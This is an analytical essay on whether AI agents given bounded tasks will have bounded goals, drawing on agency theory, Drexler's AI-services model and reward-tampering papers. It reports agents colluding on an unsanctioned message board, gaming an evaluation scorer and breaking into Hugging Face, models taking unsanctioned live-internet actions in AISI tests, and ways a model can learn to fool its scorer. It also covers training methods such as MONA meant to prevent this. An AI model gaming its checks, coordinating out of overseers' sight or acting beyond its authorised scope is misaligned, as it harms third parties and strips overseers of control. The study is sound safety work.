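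The researchers also thought that Hanson had misread Christiano's worry. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't require unusually large agency rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones and gradually build up enough influence to use against people later. If a bodyguard saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the shooting isn't part of his agency rent. Agency models estimate what an agent can gain from a job but don't cover what it does with the gains afterwards, which is where the difference between a bounded and an open goal would matter.

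Hanson objected that critics can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any field of theory. He is right that unrealistic assumptions alone aren't a reason to dismiss the models. But here the assumptions settle the points in dispute, which are whether people can foresee what an AI might do and whether they can punish it. The models therefore provide little evidence for or against a catastrophe.

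The researchers thought enforcement could plausibly still work when AI agents are about as capable as people, or when other powerful AIs help to enforce the rules. They also expected people to stop using AI agents that they couldn't hold to their agreements. A commenter thought people might not notice the problem in time.

Rauba and colleagues were more optimistic about what agency theory can offer. They considered systems in which one AI agent divides up a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. The supervising agent doesn't automatically see everything the others have read or done, and checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. If the agents' goals also differ from the supervisor's, the system meets both conditions for a principal-agent problem.

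Rauba and colleagues applied ideas from economics to *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. An agent that misbehaves out of sight resembles an employee who slacks off when the boss is away. One that hides its goals until people trust it resembles a dealer who conceals the faults in a used car. Economists have studied both problems for decades and suggested remedies such as audits, reputation systems and bonuses. Rauba and colleagues proposed a research programme and did not test whether these remedies work on AI agents.

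They also defended the assumption that agents maximise utility. They called it a deliberate simplification and thought it suited AI agents better than people, because developers train AI agents to optimise an objective. It is a separate question whether this training produces an agent that wants as much as possible of anything.

The assumption matters for their remedies because a bonus works only on an agent that wants more of what the bonus provides. If the miner already had all the money he could use, he wouldn't work harder for another $100. Similarly, an agent with a bounded goal might be safer in some ways but harder to influence with incentives. Its principal would have to rely more on checking its work, limiting what it can do, or making sure it wants the right result.

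## From bounded deliverables to bounded AI agents: the argument step by step

A homeowner has to take a roofer's aims as they come. AI developers have at least some influence over what their agents pursue, so the large number of bounded jobs could matter for AI even though it reveals little about roofers. Written out in full, the argument from those jobs to bounded AI agents has five premises:

1. Buyers purchase most valuable work as bounded deliverables.
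2. So valuable tasks have limits already, or someone can set limits for them.
3. A system that does only bounded tasks needs only bounded goals.
4. Developers can build such systems.
5. Such systems can compete with systems that have wider goals.

Someone who accepts the argument might conclude that bounded agents are possible in principle, that developers can produce them by training, or that they will be commercially competitive. Some of these conclusions can be true while others are false. For example, engineers built a working supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers for 27 years, but almost every airline kept buying slower planes.

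### Drexler's case

Drexler made the best published case for the second and third premises in his 2019 report. He started from two claims by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually quote it as a warning that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal. Drexler drew the more hopeful conclusion that intelligence can also serve a small goal, as in his translation example.

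*Instrumental convergence* is Bostrom's claim that a wide range of final goals lead to the same instrumental subgoals. Drexler stressed that this range does not include all goals, and on that basis he answered Minsky that pursuing such subgoals would waste resources in a bounded task.

He then applied this to a whole economy of AI services. Developing a translation system is a separate task from translating, and customers want both done without undue cost or delay. The surrounding work also consists of tasks that end, such as asking users what they want, choosing and configuring a system, supplying computing power, checking quality, and installing upgrades. If every task is bounded, a collection of bounded systems, each as intelligent as anyone likes, could do nearly everything people want from advanced AI, including building more such systems.

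The collection as a whole might still look acquisitive, because useful software stays in use, competition improves the technology, and successful services bring in more resources. Drexler accepted this and called these tendencies *tropisms*, a word for the way plants grow towards light. He noted that the world economy has the same tendencies today, and that they come from many separate jobs without any single agent planning them.

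This is a convincing argument that a bounded task doesn't require an open-ended goal. It is less clear how many tasks are like translation, which Drexler called an open question. He also described a task unlike translation, in which a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts could bet on falling prices and then crash a power grid. Many people would like a system that makes them as much money as possible, and that task has no set stopping point.

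### Which work is bounded

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, divided human occupations by how soon anyone can judge the work. A software developer, an architect or an artist makes something people can evaluate on its own merits. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. The head of a company sets a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until the company has followed it for some time. Barak and Edelman called the architect's goals short-term and the company head's long-term. They expected the vast majority of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals.

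So many occupations do produce results that end, but this division concerns only duration. Barak and Edelman counted choosing today's shares to maximise next week's return as a short-term goal, yet no return is high enough to satisfy it, just as no amount is high enough to satisfy the goal of earning as much as possible by Friday.

The first premise also fits ordinary jobs poorly. Most workers in rich countries are employees, and employers usually buy their time under contracts with no end date. A manager can divide the year into tasks, so the second premise may still hold, but it then depends on what managers can do rather than on how buyers purchase work.

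The most common work may not be the most valuable, either. Suppose that 95 of every 100 jobs are bounded and worth 1 each, while the other five are open-ended and worth 50 each. Bounded jobs then make up 95 per cent of jobs but only about 28 per cent of the total value (95 out of 345). These figures are invented, but some Swedish data that Barak and Edelman reproduced for another purpose hint at the same pattern. Among the men there, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees earned about three times as much as doctors. There are far more doctors, and pay is only a rough guide to value, so this doesn't refute the premise, but it does suggest that counting contracts is a poor way to establish it.

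A bounded job is often part of an unbounded effort. For example, a housebuilding company that wants as much profit as it can get orders a survey, then plans, foundations and roofs, each under a contract that ends. When the last house sells, the company buys another field. The roofer's job can be bounded because the company keeps the open-ended aim and decides what to order next.

An AI system could take over the roofer's work without taking over that aim. The difficulty starts if the system also takes over the ordering. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that companies would have a strong reason to allow this. Once one AI gives strategic advice and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company no longer needs the chief executive. Someone then joins the narrow systems together and may well give the combined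 system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Dividing up the work also means that something has to put the pieces together. Ngo thought that a service for combining other services to do unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to manage complex plans from start to finish. If it had a goal of its own, it could use the bounded services to pursue that goal. He guessed that Drexler would answer that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. In that case, they disagree about how well such a coordinator would compete.

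*Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about Drexler's report, discusses the related worry that AI services may be naturally better at objective targets, such as "maximize profits from this corporation", than at vague ones, such as making the corporation act responsibly. A service could then follow its customer's order exactly, and the order would have no upper limit.

So the second premise is probably true of most individual pieces of work, but it is doubtful for the decision about which piece to do next.

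### What a task needs and what a system has

The third premise is about the goals a system *needs*, and is easily misread as a claim about the goals it *will have*. A homeowner needs only a finished roof, but the firm that finishes it may want to roof every house in the county, and inspecting the roof won't reveal that.

Training also fails to distinguish a system that cares only about the task from one that does the task now for the sake of something later, because developers adjust a model according to how well it does the task, and both systems can do well. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay thought that this might favour wider goals. The commenter argued that only a narrow range of short-term goals would lead a very capable system to do well in training, whereas many long-term goals would, since doing well gives developers no reason to change the system's goal. Someone replied that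 this was plausible but speculative, because it is very hard to predict which of the goals that fit the training a system will end up with.

Barak and Edelman themselves thought that short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the goal has some causal link to the training score or a lasting correlation with it. Their example was GPT-3, an early large language model trained to predict the next word of human text. Once a passage has repeated the word "blah" ten times or so, the next word is very easy to predict. If GPT-3 were trying to maximise its total score over a long passage, it would accept a few bad scores at the start and then write "blah" for ever, but it doesn't do this. This is decent evidence that scoring each step separately needn't produce a system that plans for its total score, but it doesn't rule out goals unrelated to the score.

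In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) gave a more general reason for optimism. Training selects a model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it, for how well they perform tasks. It doesn't select whole systems for staying in existence, so there is no particular reason for a basic survival drive to appear. But he listed several ways a system could still come to behave as if it had one, including *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and error against a score), imitation of the people in the training data, and economic pressure on AI systems and companies.

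The third premise is therefore true as worded but too weak for the argument, which requires that a system with bounded tasks will tend to have bounded goals. How buyers pay for work is not evidence for or against that claim.

### Whether developers would build them

*Scheming AIs* is a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether models might fake good behaviour to gain power. He thought there would plausibly be strong incentives to train AI for long-term goals, because people want things like the highest possible profit for their company over the next year.

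Even safety training pushes in this direction. A developer who trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help with a bomb even if nobody will set the bomb off for ten years. A system also shouldn't poison the next century's drinking water while doing a job that takes an afternoon. This complicates the third premise too, because a roofer's duty not to leave asbestos in the garden lasts beyond the roof's completion date. Carlsmith thought people might handle such dangers in other ways, for example by judging the consequences of a model's proposals themselves.

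He also thought short-term goals would be enough for a lot of useful work in AI safety research, such as writing papers under supervision, running short experiments, finding bugs and testing security. They might even be enough for some long projects. Suppose an entrepreneur wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. Throughout the project, an AI proposes one step at a time and cares only about whether she approves that step. If she can recognise a good step, and the AI can't seize control of the approval process, its best way to win her approval is to propose steps that really lead to the billion.

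The method depends on her judgement. If the AI can persuade her to approve plans that won't work, Carlsmith expected her to get plans that look good but fail, a much smaller problem than plans for taking over the world. He took other worries more seriously. Some of the tasks that matter most may be too hard for people to check. Developers may not have enough control over which goals training produces, and someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one. Training a long-term system directly may also work better, and he thought people might well do it.

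Developers could also drift towards longer goals without meaning to, as another comment on Barak and Edelman's essay suggested. A company might train an AI to write code and score it on how well the code runs for an hour. If the AI learns to make that hour look good at the expense of the rest of the day, the obvious remedy is to score it on the whole day, and later perhaps on the month. The company could instead have reviewers judge the code without considering how it performs, but the code would probably be somewhat worse.

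Two researchers proposed in 2025 to limit a system's abilities and effects instead of its goal. Their "bounded AI" would be capable enough to be very useful in one field, but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe. Its effects inside and outside that field would be limited, and people would be able to interrupt it before any damage became unacceptable. The more damage it could do, the more certain its operators would have to be that they could stop it. They thought AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was an existing example. It could remove bottlenecks in biology and will not cause a catastrophe on its own.

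These are limits on means, so they could work even if training left a system with an open-ended goal, but they reduce the range of jobs it can do. In medical research or life-critical software, useful abilities are hard to separate from harmful ones. The researchers also ruled out dangerous fields that people understand poorly, including automating AI safety research as a whole. They were optimistic partly because models in early 2025 had uneven abilities. Some could answer doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly, though the researchers didn't claim to know how long that unevenness would last.

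### Competing with wider goals

Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI risk, argued against the fifth premise in 2026. He said that a chatbot isn't very useful compared with a system that can complete an open-ended goal like "make me money", and that this is why every AI company is trying to build agents that excel at long-term goals. He also saw the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a sign that completing tasks can become a goal in itself.

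If Todd is right about what the companies are doing, they presumably expect such agents to be more profitable. But a long task can still have a bounded goal. A three-week software project may have a specification, an acceptance test and a delivery date. Demand for agents that can work for three weeks is therefore good evidence against very short horizons, but weaker evidence against bounded goals.

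In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubted that the market would favour the most goal-directed systems. She described "weak pseudo-agents", which tend to bring about a result but don't search for new ways to do it. A household robot could keep a house tidy by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, go north", and nothing in it would lead it to improve itself or buy the neighbouring houses. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and Grace thought buyers of AI might have similar preferences.

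Suppose a system with a wide goal would earn its owner 100 and a more limited one would earn 90. The wide-goal system also has a 2 per cent chance of doing damage worth 1,000, so its expected damage is 20. An owner who paid for all the damage would expect 80 from it and choose the limited system. An owner who paid for only a quarter would expect 95 and choose the wide-goal system. Grace made the same point without numbers, arguing that companies will probably choose more goal-directed systems than would be best for society because other people bear some of the harm.

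Grace also compared AI agents with people who use AI as a tool. People who are quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but they probably don't make better decisions about large sums, because everyone else uses a calculator for those. Similarly, a person with a good AI tool might nearly match an agent on a large one-off decision. The agent would have a bigger advantage when events move fast and require many small choices.

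Barak and Edelman imagined a similar contest between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run by AI alone. The advisers explain each decision in terms that people can check, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody can verify until it succeeds, so the owners have to trust it.

They expected the AI chief executive to have little advantage, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate long-range plans to help much, just as a better computer can't forecast the weather for a particular day next year. They also thought that long plans would be hard to learn. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a system completes a 10-step plan about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰) and a 50-step plan about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰), so it has few successes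 to learn from. They wrote this in 2022, when they could say that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it heavily to train models that write software, which weakens this part of the argument.

Commenters found other gaps. More resources and better technology remain useful over long periods, and an agent can accumulate both without detailed forecasts. An agent with no special talent for ten-year plans could also pursue a long-term goal through short ones, such as breaking into computers. Barak and Edelman had cited the fact that Swedish chief executives scored lower than doctors on cognitive tests as evidence that intelligence matters less in long-term work. But if boards also select for charisma, for example, their chief executives' average score will be lower even if every extra point of intelligence helps.

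Another commenter asked how easily a human advised by an AI could become its mouthpiece. Barak and Edelman themselves mentioned chess, which is a discouraging precedent. Teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs alone, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since a large jump in the programs' strength, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. Unlike chess players, companies have a reason to keep people involved, since customers and partners may be more willing to trust a firm with a human in charge.

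Ngo described a trade-off in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. His own critique of Drexler was an example of work that is hard to divide. It depended on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Designers could require that people understand what every part does, but systems that learn their own internal structure have often outperformed ones people designed.

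### What the number of bounded jobs supports

The case that bounded agents are possible in principle doesn't depend on statistics about contracts. Translation software already works very well without any apparent goals about the future, and Drexler's argument from orthogonality would be just as strong if most jobs never ended.

Bounded deliverables help a little with training, because a job with an acceptance test comes with a way to score attempts. But the score is no evidence about which goal the system learned, just as a sound roof is no evidence about what the roofer plans to do with the money.

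Bounded deliverables bear most directly on the market for agents, though less than they seem to. If most buyers want one roof, an agent that wants only to finish one roof will find plenty of work, and a homeowner who gets a good roof won't care that another agent could have done much more. In that sense, bounded agents could well be good enough. But an agent with a wider goal can bid for the same roof, and a bounded job doesn't make the bounded agent cheaper or better at it. To show that bounded agents would be competitive, someone would have to compare the two kinds of agent on cost, performance and harm.

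"Good enough for most jobs" may also be too low a standard for safety. If 99 companies in 100 used bounded agents, a very capable unbounded agent at the remaining company could still do great damage. Ngo expected that people would eventually build agents that maximise without limit, and doubted that global coordination could prevent it.

### Whether ambitious contractors point the other way

Some people might draw the opposite lesson from contractors. Even those who do one bounded job at a time often want more, so perhaps any AI capable of doing their work will too. Ngo started from a broader version of this assumption, that it makes sense to expect general AI to pursue open-ended goals because humans, the only example of general intelligence so far, do.

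This also fails as an argument that bounded AI is impossible. The ambitious roofer brought his ambition to the contract, along with his upbringing, his bills and his evolved drives. An AI agent, by contrast, may have no aims before training, and the process that teaches it the job may also shape what it pursues. Ambitious roofers would be about equally common whether or not bounded AI was possible, so the likelihood ratio for their existence is close to 1.

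*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes rejecting such comparisons as central to Drexler's thinking. Every intelligence people have known came from evolution, where survival was a precondition for everything else. Drexler thought AI development was more like breeding dogs and cattle, which people have selected for usefulness and docility. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry similarly contrasted the fixed drives of evolved creatures with the narrow targets of digital systems, and remarked that a language model will sit there forever if nobody asks it anything. That is true of a chatbot, but it is little evidence of how an agent will behave once someone has set it to work.

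Contractors may still matter because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by or about people who want money, power and a longer life. Drexler accepted that models learn these patterns and can act on them in some contexts, though he thought developers could modify them in ways they couldn't modify a basic drive. An AI might therefore pick up the ambitious roofer's habits by reading about people like him. If so, the cause would be its training text, which its developers can change.

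## Pay, reward and goals in AI agents given bounded tasks

A roofer does the work and gets the money, so it is reasonable to ask whether the payment terms reveal something about his aims. When a company buys work from an AI agent, the vendor gets the money and the model gets nothing. Any evidence the payment terms gave about goals would therefore be about the vendor's goals, not the model's.

### How vendors charge for AI work

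Language models read and write text in *tokens*, each usually a word or part of a word, and developers mostly charge by the token. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long-running work, at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. For agents that Anthropic hosts, the customer also pays $0.08 for each hour of running time. An hour of coding that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 costs 20 cents for reading, 30 for writing and 8 for running time, or 58 cents in total. This is close to a time-and-materials contract, under which a plumber charges by the hour and adds the cost of parts. If the job is harder than expected, the customer pays for the extra tokens.

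Other vendors charge for a finished result. Intercom's *Get the #1 AI Agent* offers Fin, a customer-service agent, at $0.99 per outcome. The main kind of outcome is a "resolution", meaning the customer asks for no further help after Fin's last answer. Intercom charges nothing if Fin passes the conversation to a person without reaching an outcome. Like a fixed-price contractor, Intercom thus gains on a short conversation and loses money on a long one. The test for a resolution looks rather generous to Intercom, since a customer who gives up in frustration also asks for no further help.

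Some vendors price the same agent in several ways. Salesforce (2025) charged $2 per conversation for its Agentforce agents, then added the option to pay $0.10 per action, such as updating a customer's record. A later price list, Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, also offers $2 per resolution and unmetered use for $125 per employee per month. In one of Salesforce's examples, a shopper asks where an order is, and the agent checks who the shopper is and looks up the order. Those two actions cost $0.20 when priced by the action, compared with $2 when priced by the conversation. Salesforce compared its per-action pricing to paying a lawyer $300 an hour and a neighbour's teenager $30 an hour to mow the lawn.

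The same model can also be sold under both kinds of payment terms. Fortune (2024) reported that Intercom had switched Fin from an OpenAI model to Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's *Customer story* likewise described Fin as powered by Claude. Anthropic charged for Claude by the token, while Intercom charged for Claude's answers by the result. If payment terms revealed a model's goals, Claude would have had one kind of goal when a programmer used it directly and another when it answered a shopper through Fin. Lockheed had a similar mixture of contracts, although Lockheed, unlike Claude, received the money from both kinds.

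Payment terms might still affect a model indirectly. A vendor that charges by the result saves money if its model finishes in fewer steps, so it has more reason to train the model to be brief than a vendor that charges by the token. But this effect depends on how the vendor chooses to train the model, so anyone studying the model would learn more from its training than from the payment terms.

### The vendor's reason to overcount

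Suppose a million tokens cost a vendor $8 to produce and sell for $10. In terms of the earlier payment formula, the buyer pays 1.25*C* and the vendor earns 0.25*C*, so the vendor earns more when the model writes more. Profit rises in proportion to cost, as it does under the percentage fee that Congress bans. The main difference is that the buyer knows the price per token in advance and can switch to a rival if the bills get too high.

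Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, studied how a vendor could earn more in a more direct way, by lying about the token count. A text can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. If the model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the vendor could claim that it wrote "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. The customer sees the same word either way, and the two extra tokens add to the bill without adding to the cost of generating the answer. The vendor's profit is what the customer pays for the reported tokens, minus the cost of generating the real ones and of making the report look plausible.

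Competition could make this worse. Suppose an honest vendor charges $10 per million tokens. A dishonest one could advertise $8, report 25 per cent more tokens and earn the same amount per answer. It would also attract more customers because its price looks lower.

One possible remedy is to make vendors disclose the probability the model assigned to each token, so that customers can challenge an unlikely split. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is computationally very hard in general, but a dishonest vendor can overcharge without finding it. On 600 prompts, a quick method let the vendor overcharge by up to 11.2 per cent for one small Llama model, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the method. With stricter standards of plausibility, the overcharge fell to 1.8 per cent and then 0.28 per cent. The method worked when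 the model's output was more random than usual, as developers often want for creative writing.

Their preferred remedy is to charge by the character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the vendor splits it, so the vendor gains nothing by lying about the split. They proved that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that amount to adding up a price for each character remove the incentive to lie. The vendor's margin would then vary between answers, since its costs would still depend on tokens. Charging by the character also wouldn't stop a vendor from training its model to be wordy, because longer answers have more characters.

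The study shows that vendors have this incentive, not that any vendor has acted on it. In the Damascus example, the model wrote two tokens and the vendor cheated without changing the model, so any greed involved was the vendor's and not part of the model's goals.

### Why reward is not a wage

In reinforcement learning, a "reward" is a score used to train a model, although the word makes the process sound like employment. A developer gives the model a task, the model makes many attempts, and a scoring system gives each attempt a number. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model receives nothing that it could save or spend. For example, suppose a model sorts lists correctly half the time, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. After a round of training, it might be correct 55 per cent of the time.

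A wage motivates people by helping them get what they already want, as when the roofer works for money to buy a boat. Reward doesn't require the model to have prior goals, so Drexler's comparison with dog breeding fits it better than a comparison with employment. Developers also usually stop giving rewards once they release a model, and the model continues sorting lists, whereas a roofer whose customers stopped paying would look for other work.

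In section 18 of his 2019 report, Drexler argued that "RL systems do not seek RL rewards" (RL is reinforcement learning) and need not produce agents at all. In his view, they also don't generally treat a reward as an addition to utility. He distinguished the training system from the agent it may produce and from the people who built the system. Developers can also pool the experience of many machines. If a fleet of self-driving cars learns together, one car's score changes how all of them drive, and it is hard to say which car earned the reward. Drexler warned in the same section that such systems remain potentially dangerous.

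Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued for nearly the opposite conclusion about very capable agents in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from experience whether its reward depends on the box or on what the camera sees, because the two have always matched. It could find out by holding a card that reads 1 in front of the camera. If the reward follows the card, the agent can get the highest possible reward without improving anything. They expected it to keep using resources to stop anyone from taking the card away, much as the broomstick keeps adding water to a full cauldron.

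Drexler's claim is about what training by reward is, while Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assumed an agent that chooses its actions for the reward it expects and argued about what it would do. Whether training produces that kind of agent is an open question. A model that simply sorts lists correctly will score as well as one that sorts them for the sake of the score.

A model that only tries to solve problems and one that tries to get a high score will score differently when the scorer makes mistakes. Suppose both can solve 95 of 100 problems, and the scorer would accept fake answers to the other five. The first model scores 95, while the second can reach 100, so training favours the second. The more mistakes a scorer makes, the more reason there is to worry that a model will learn to seek the score itself.

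Even a model that aims to score well might have a bounded goal. It may aim only to pass the current task, as a learner driver wants to pass the driving test and has no reason to take it again.

### What agents did when given bounded tasks

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published its report on 26 August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

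Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the exercises within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the evaluation's scorer to accept the cheats. OpenAI had earlier said, according to the news site The Decoder, that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Either explanation fits agents that were trying to pass an evaluation.

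About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, but others may have had no occasion to join, so the 500 can't all be counted as examples of restraint. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, pointed out that the agents got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. If one agent's message started the attack, the behaviour of the 700 that took part is much less informative than 700 separate decisions would be.

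The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident later that month. It ran several models on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs, some directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, described the attempts as unsuccessful and reported no known harm.

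According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. The agents didn't break out of their test environment. These results are therefore a poor estimate of how often the models would do such things for ordinary customers, who use them with the filters on and rarely ask them to attack anything.

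AISI found no unsanctioned action in the other 112 runs, or 92 per cent. Five of the seven models it tested never went out of scope. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's. If AISI had divided the runs evenly, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have gone out of scope in roughly half of its runs. The share of runs without unsanctioned action could therefore differ greatly between models, even though it was 92 per cent overall.

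A clean record over 17 runs is also only limited evidence that a model will stay in scope. If a model goes out of scope with probability *p* on each run, its chance of 17 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁷, which is about 5 per cent when *p* = 0.16. So a model with 17 clean runs could still go out of scope several per cent of the time, and even a rate of 16 per cent is hard to rule out.

A third episode involved an unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That description covers anything from a model that overstepped constantly to one that did so in one run out of a hundred, which a developer might still consider too often.

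### Overreach from a bounded goal

The tasks in the two July incidents had a defined end, and some agents went well outside them. This is good evidence that a bounded task doesn't reliably produce bounded behaviour. But an agent with a bounded goal and no limits on how it pursues that goal could behave the same way, so the incidents don't show that the agents had unbounded goals.

A student who wants to pass one exam might break into the school office to copy the paper. The break-in shows that he will go further than he should to pass, but not that he wants to pass every exam in the country. Once he has his certificate, he may never break into anything again. The agents at Hugging Face might have been like this student, breaking rules for a limited goal. They kept working for days after finding a cheat, but this doesn't show whether their goal was limited, because the scorer hadn't yet accepted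 the cheat and the agents hadn't reached their result.

Actions that don't help with the task would be better evidence of a wider goal. Scientific American reported that some agents in AISI's tests left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. This could be a sign of plans that went beyond the run, or the agents may just not have cleaned up. To tell which, an investigator would need to know whether the agent made the materials for its own next step or had some reason to expect a successor.

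A mistaken belief could also explain some of the behaviour. AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent that mistook the live internet for part of the exercise might have thought everything it did was within scope. Levine gave the example of a pizza delivery drone whose map marks a motorway as the customer's address. The drone will put the pizza down in traffic, although there is nothing wrong with its goal.

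The runs that stayed in scope are just as hard to interpret. An agent with an open goal may stay in scope because the permitted route is easiest, because it can't do anything else, or because it has learned to respect limits on its means. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents with open goals overstep in 12 per cent of runs like AISI's, and agents with bounded goals but no limits on their means do so in 8 per cent. One run with an overstep would then favour an open goal by a ratio of 12/8, or 1.5, and one clean run would favour a bounded goal by 92/88, or about 1.05, so neither would be strong evidence.

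The distinction makes no immediate difference to the owner of the system that the agents attack. The neighbour lost a shed even though the painter wanted only one white fence. The distinction matters more to developers, because restricting what an agent may do would deal with the student's kind of overreach, but an agent with an open goal would keep looking for ways round the limits.

### Training limits in

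Developers have also tried to build limits into training. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one method in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning can score a whole series of steps by its final result, so a model may learn early steps that are useful only because they make a later cheat possible. Under MONA, an overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the future, and what happens afterwards never changes that step's score. The overseer resembles Carlsmith's entrepreneur, who approves an AI's proposals one at a time.

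Suppose a model can begin a task with an honest step or with one that sets up a cheat. The honest step leads to a final score of 10 and the set-up leads to 15, so ordinary training favours the set-up. If the overseer gives the honest step 6 and the set-up only 2, because the set-up looks pointless or suspicious, MONA favours the honest step. The final score of 15 doesn't affect how the model learns to choose the first step.

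In one MONA experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its final score depended on whether the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. Under MONA, the score for the first step depended on the quality of the tests, so making them easy no longer helped. In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinarily trained agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, whereas the MONA agent pushed in one.

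A model trained with MONA won't learn to take a first step that looks useless to the overseer, even if that step would have worked well. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step.

MONA limits the duration of an agent's goals but doesn't make them satiable. It removes the training incentive for plans whose reward comes several steps later, an incentive that could encourage a days-long effort to fool a scorer. But a model trained this way might still try to maximize approval at every step, and it might have learned some goal other than approval. The experiments measured task performance and cheating, but not what the agents would do with spare resources after finishing the task.

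### Models' attitudes to risk

New measurements of how AI models handle risk might seem to show more directly whether those models can have enough. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models choices between a certain payoff and a gamble. In the basic version, the gamble paid 20 points of play money half the time and nothing otherwise, and the certain payoff varied from 5 to 15 points. The researchers estimated each model's *certainty equivalent*, the certain payoff it valued as much as the gamble. A risk-neutral model should prefer the gamble to a certain 9 points and be indifferent at 10, and the study treated an estimate of about 9.5 as perfect risk neutrality.

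OpenAI's full-size models moved towards that figure over time, with estimates of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggested that newer models increasingly solve the problem by calculating the average payoff. Earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when they could see all the choices together or explain their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

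A model that maximises average points treats the twentieth point as worth as much as the first, so it shows no satiation within the game. But this may be weak evidence about what the model wants, since a student can correctly answer an expected-value question about marbles without wanting an unlimited number of them.

Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the trend. It was more cautious, and its answers varied more when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Its standard deviation was the highest of the frontier models, which makes it the least stable, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. Its certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it chose for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in all three cases.

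The researchers also told models that their final points would decide how much extra computing power they received for later tasks. A model that wanted as much computing power as possible on average should have stayed risk-neutral. Opus 5 became more cautious, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change. Across all the consequences tested, including money for a human, 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were towards caution.

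As with the contractors, caution can come from satiation or from a dislike of risk, and Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't separate the two. One of their experiments offers a clue. They raised the average payoff of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, with each gamble paying either half or one and a half times its average. Opus 5 would give up about 5 per cent of the average payoff for certainty at $10, and about 15 per cent at $10 million.

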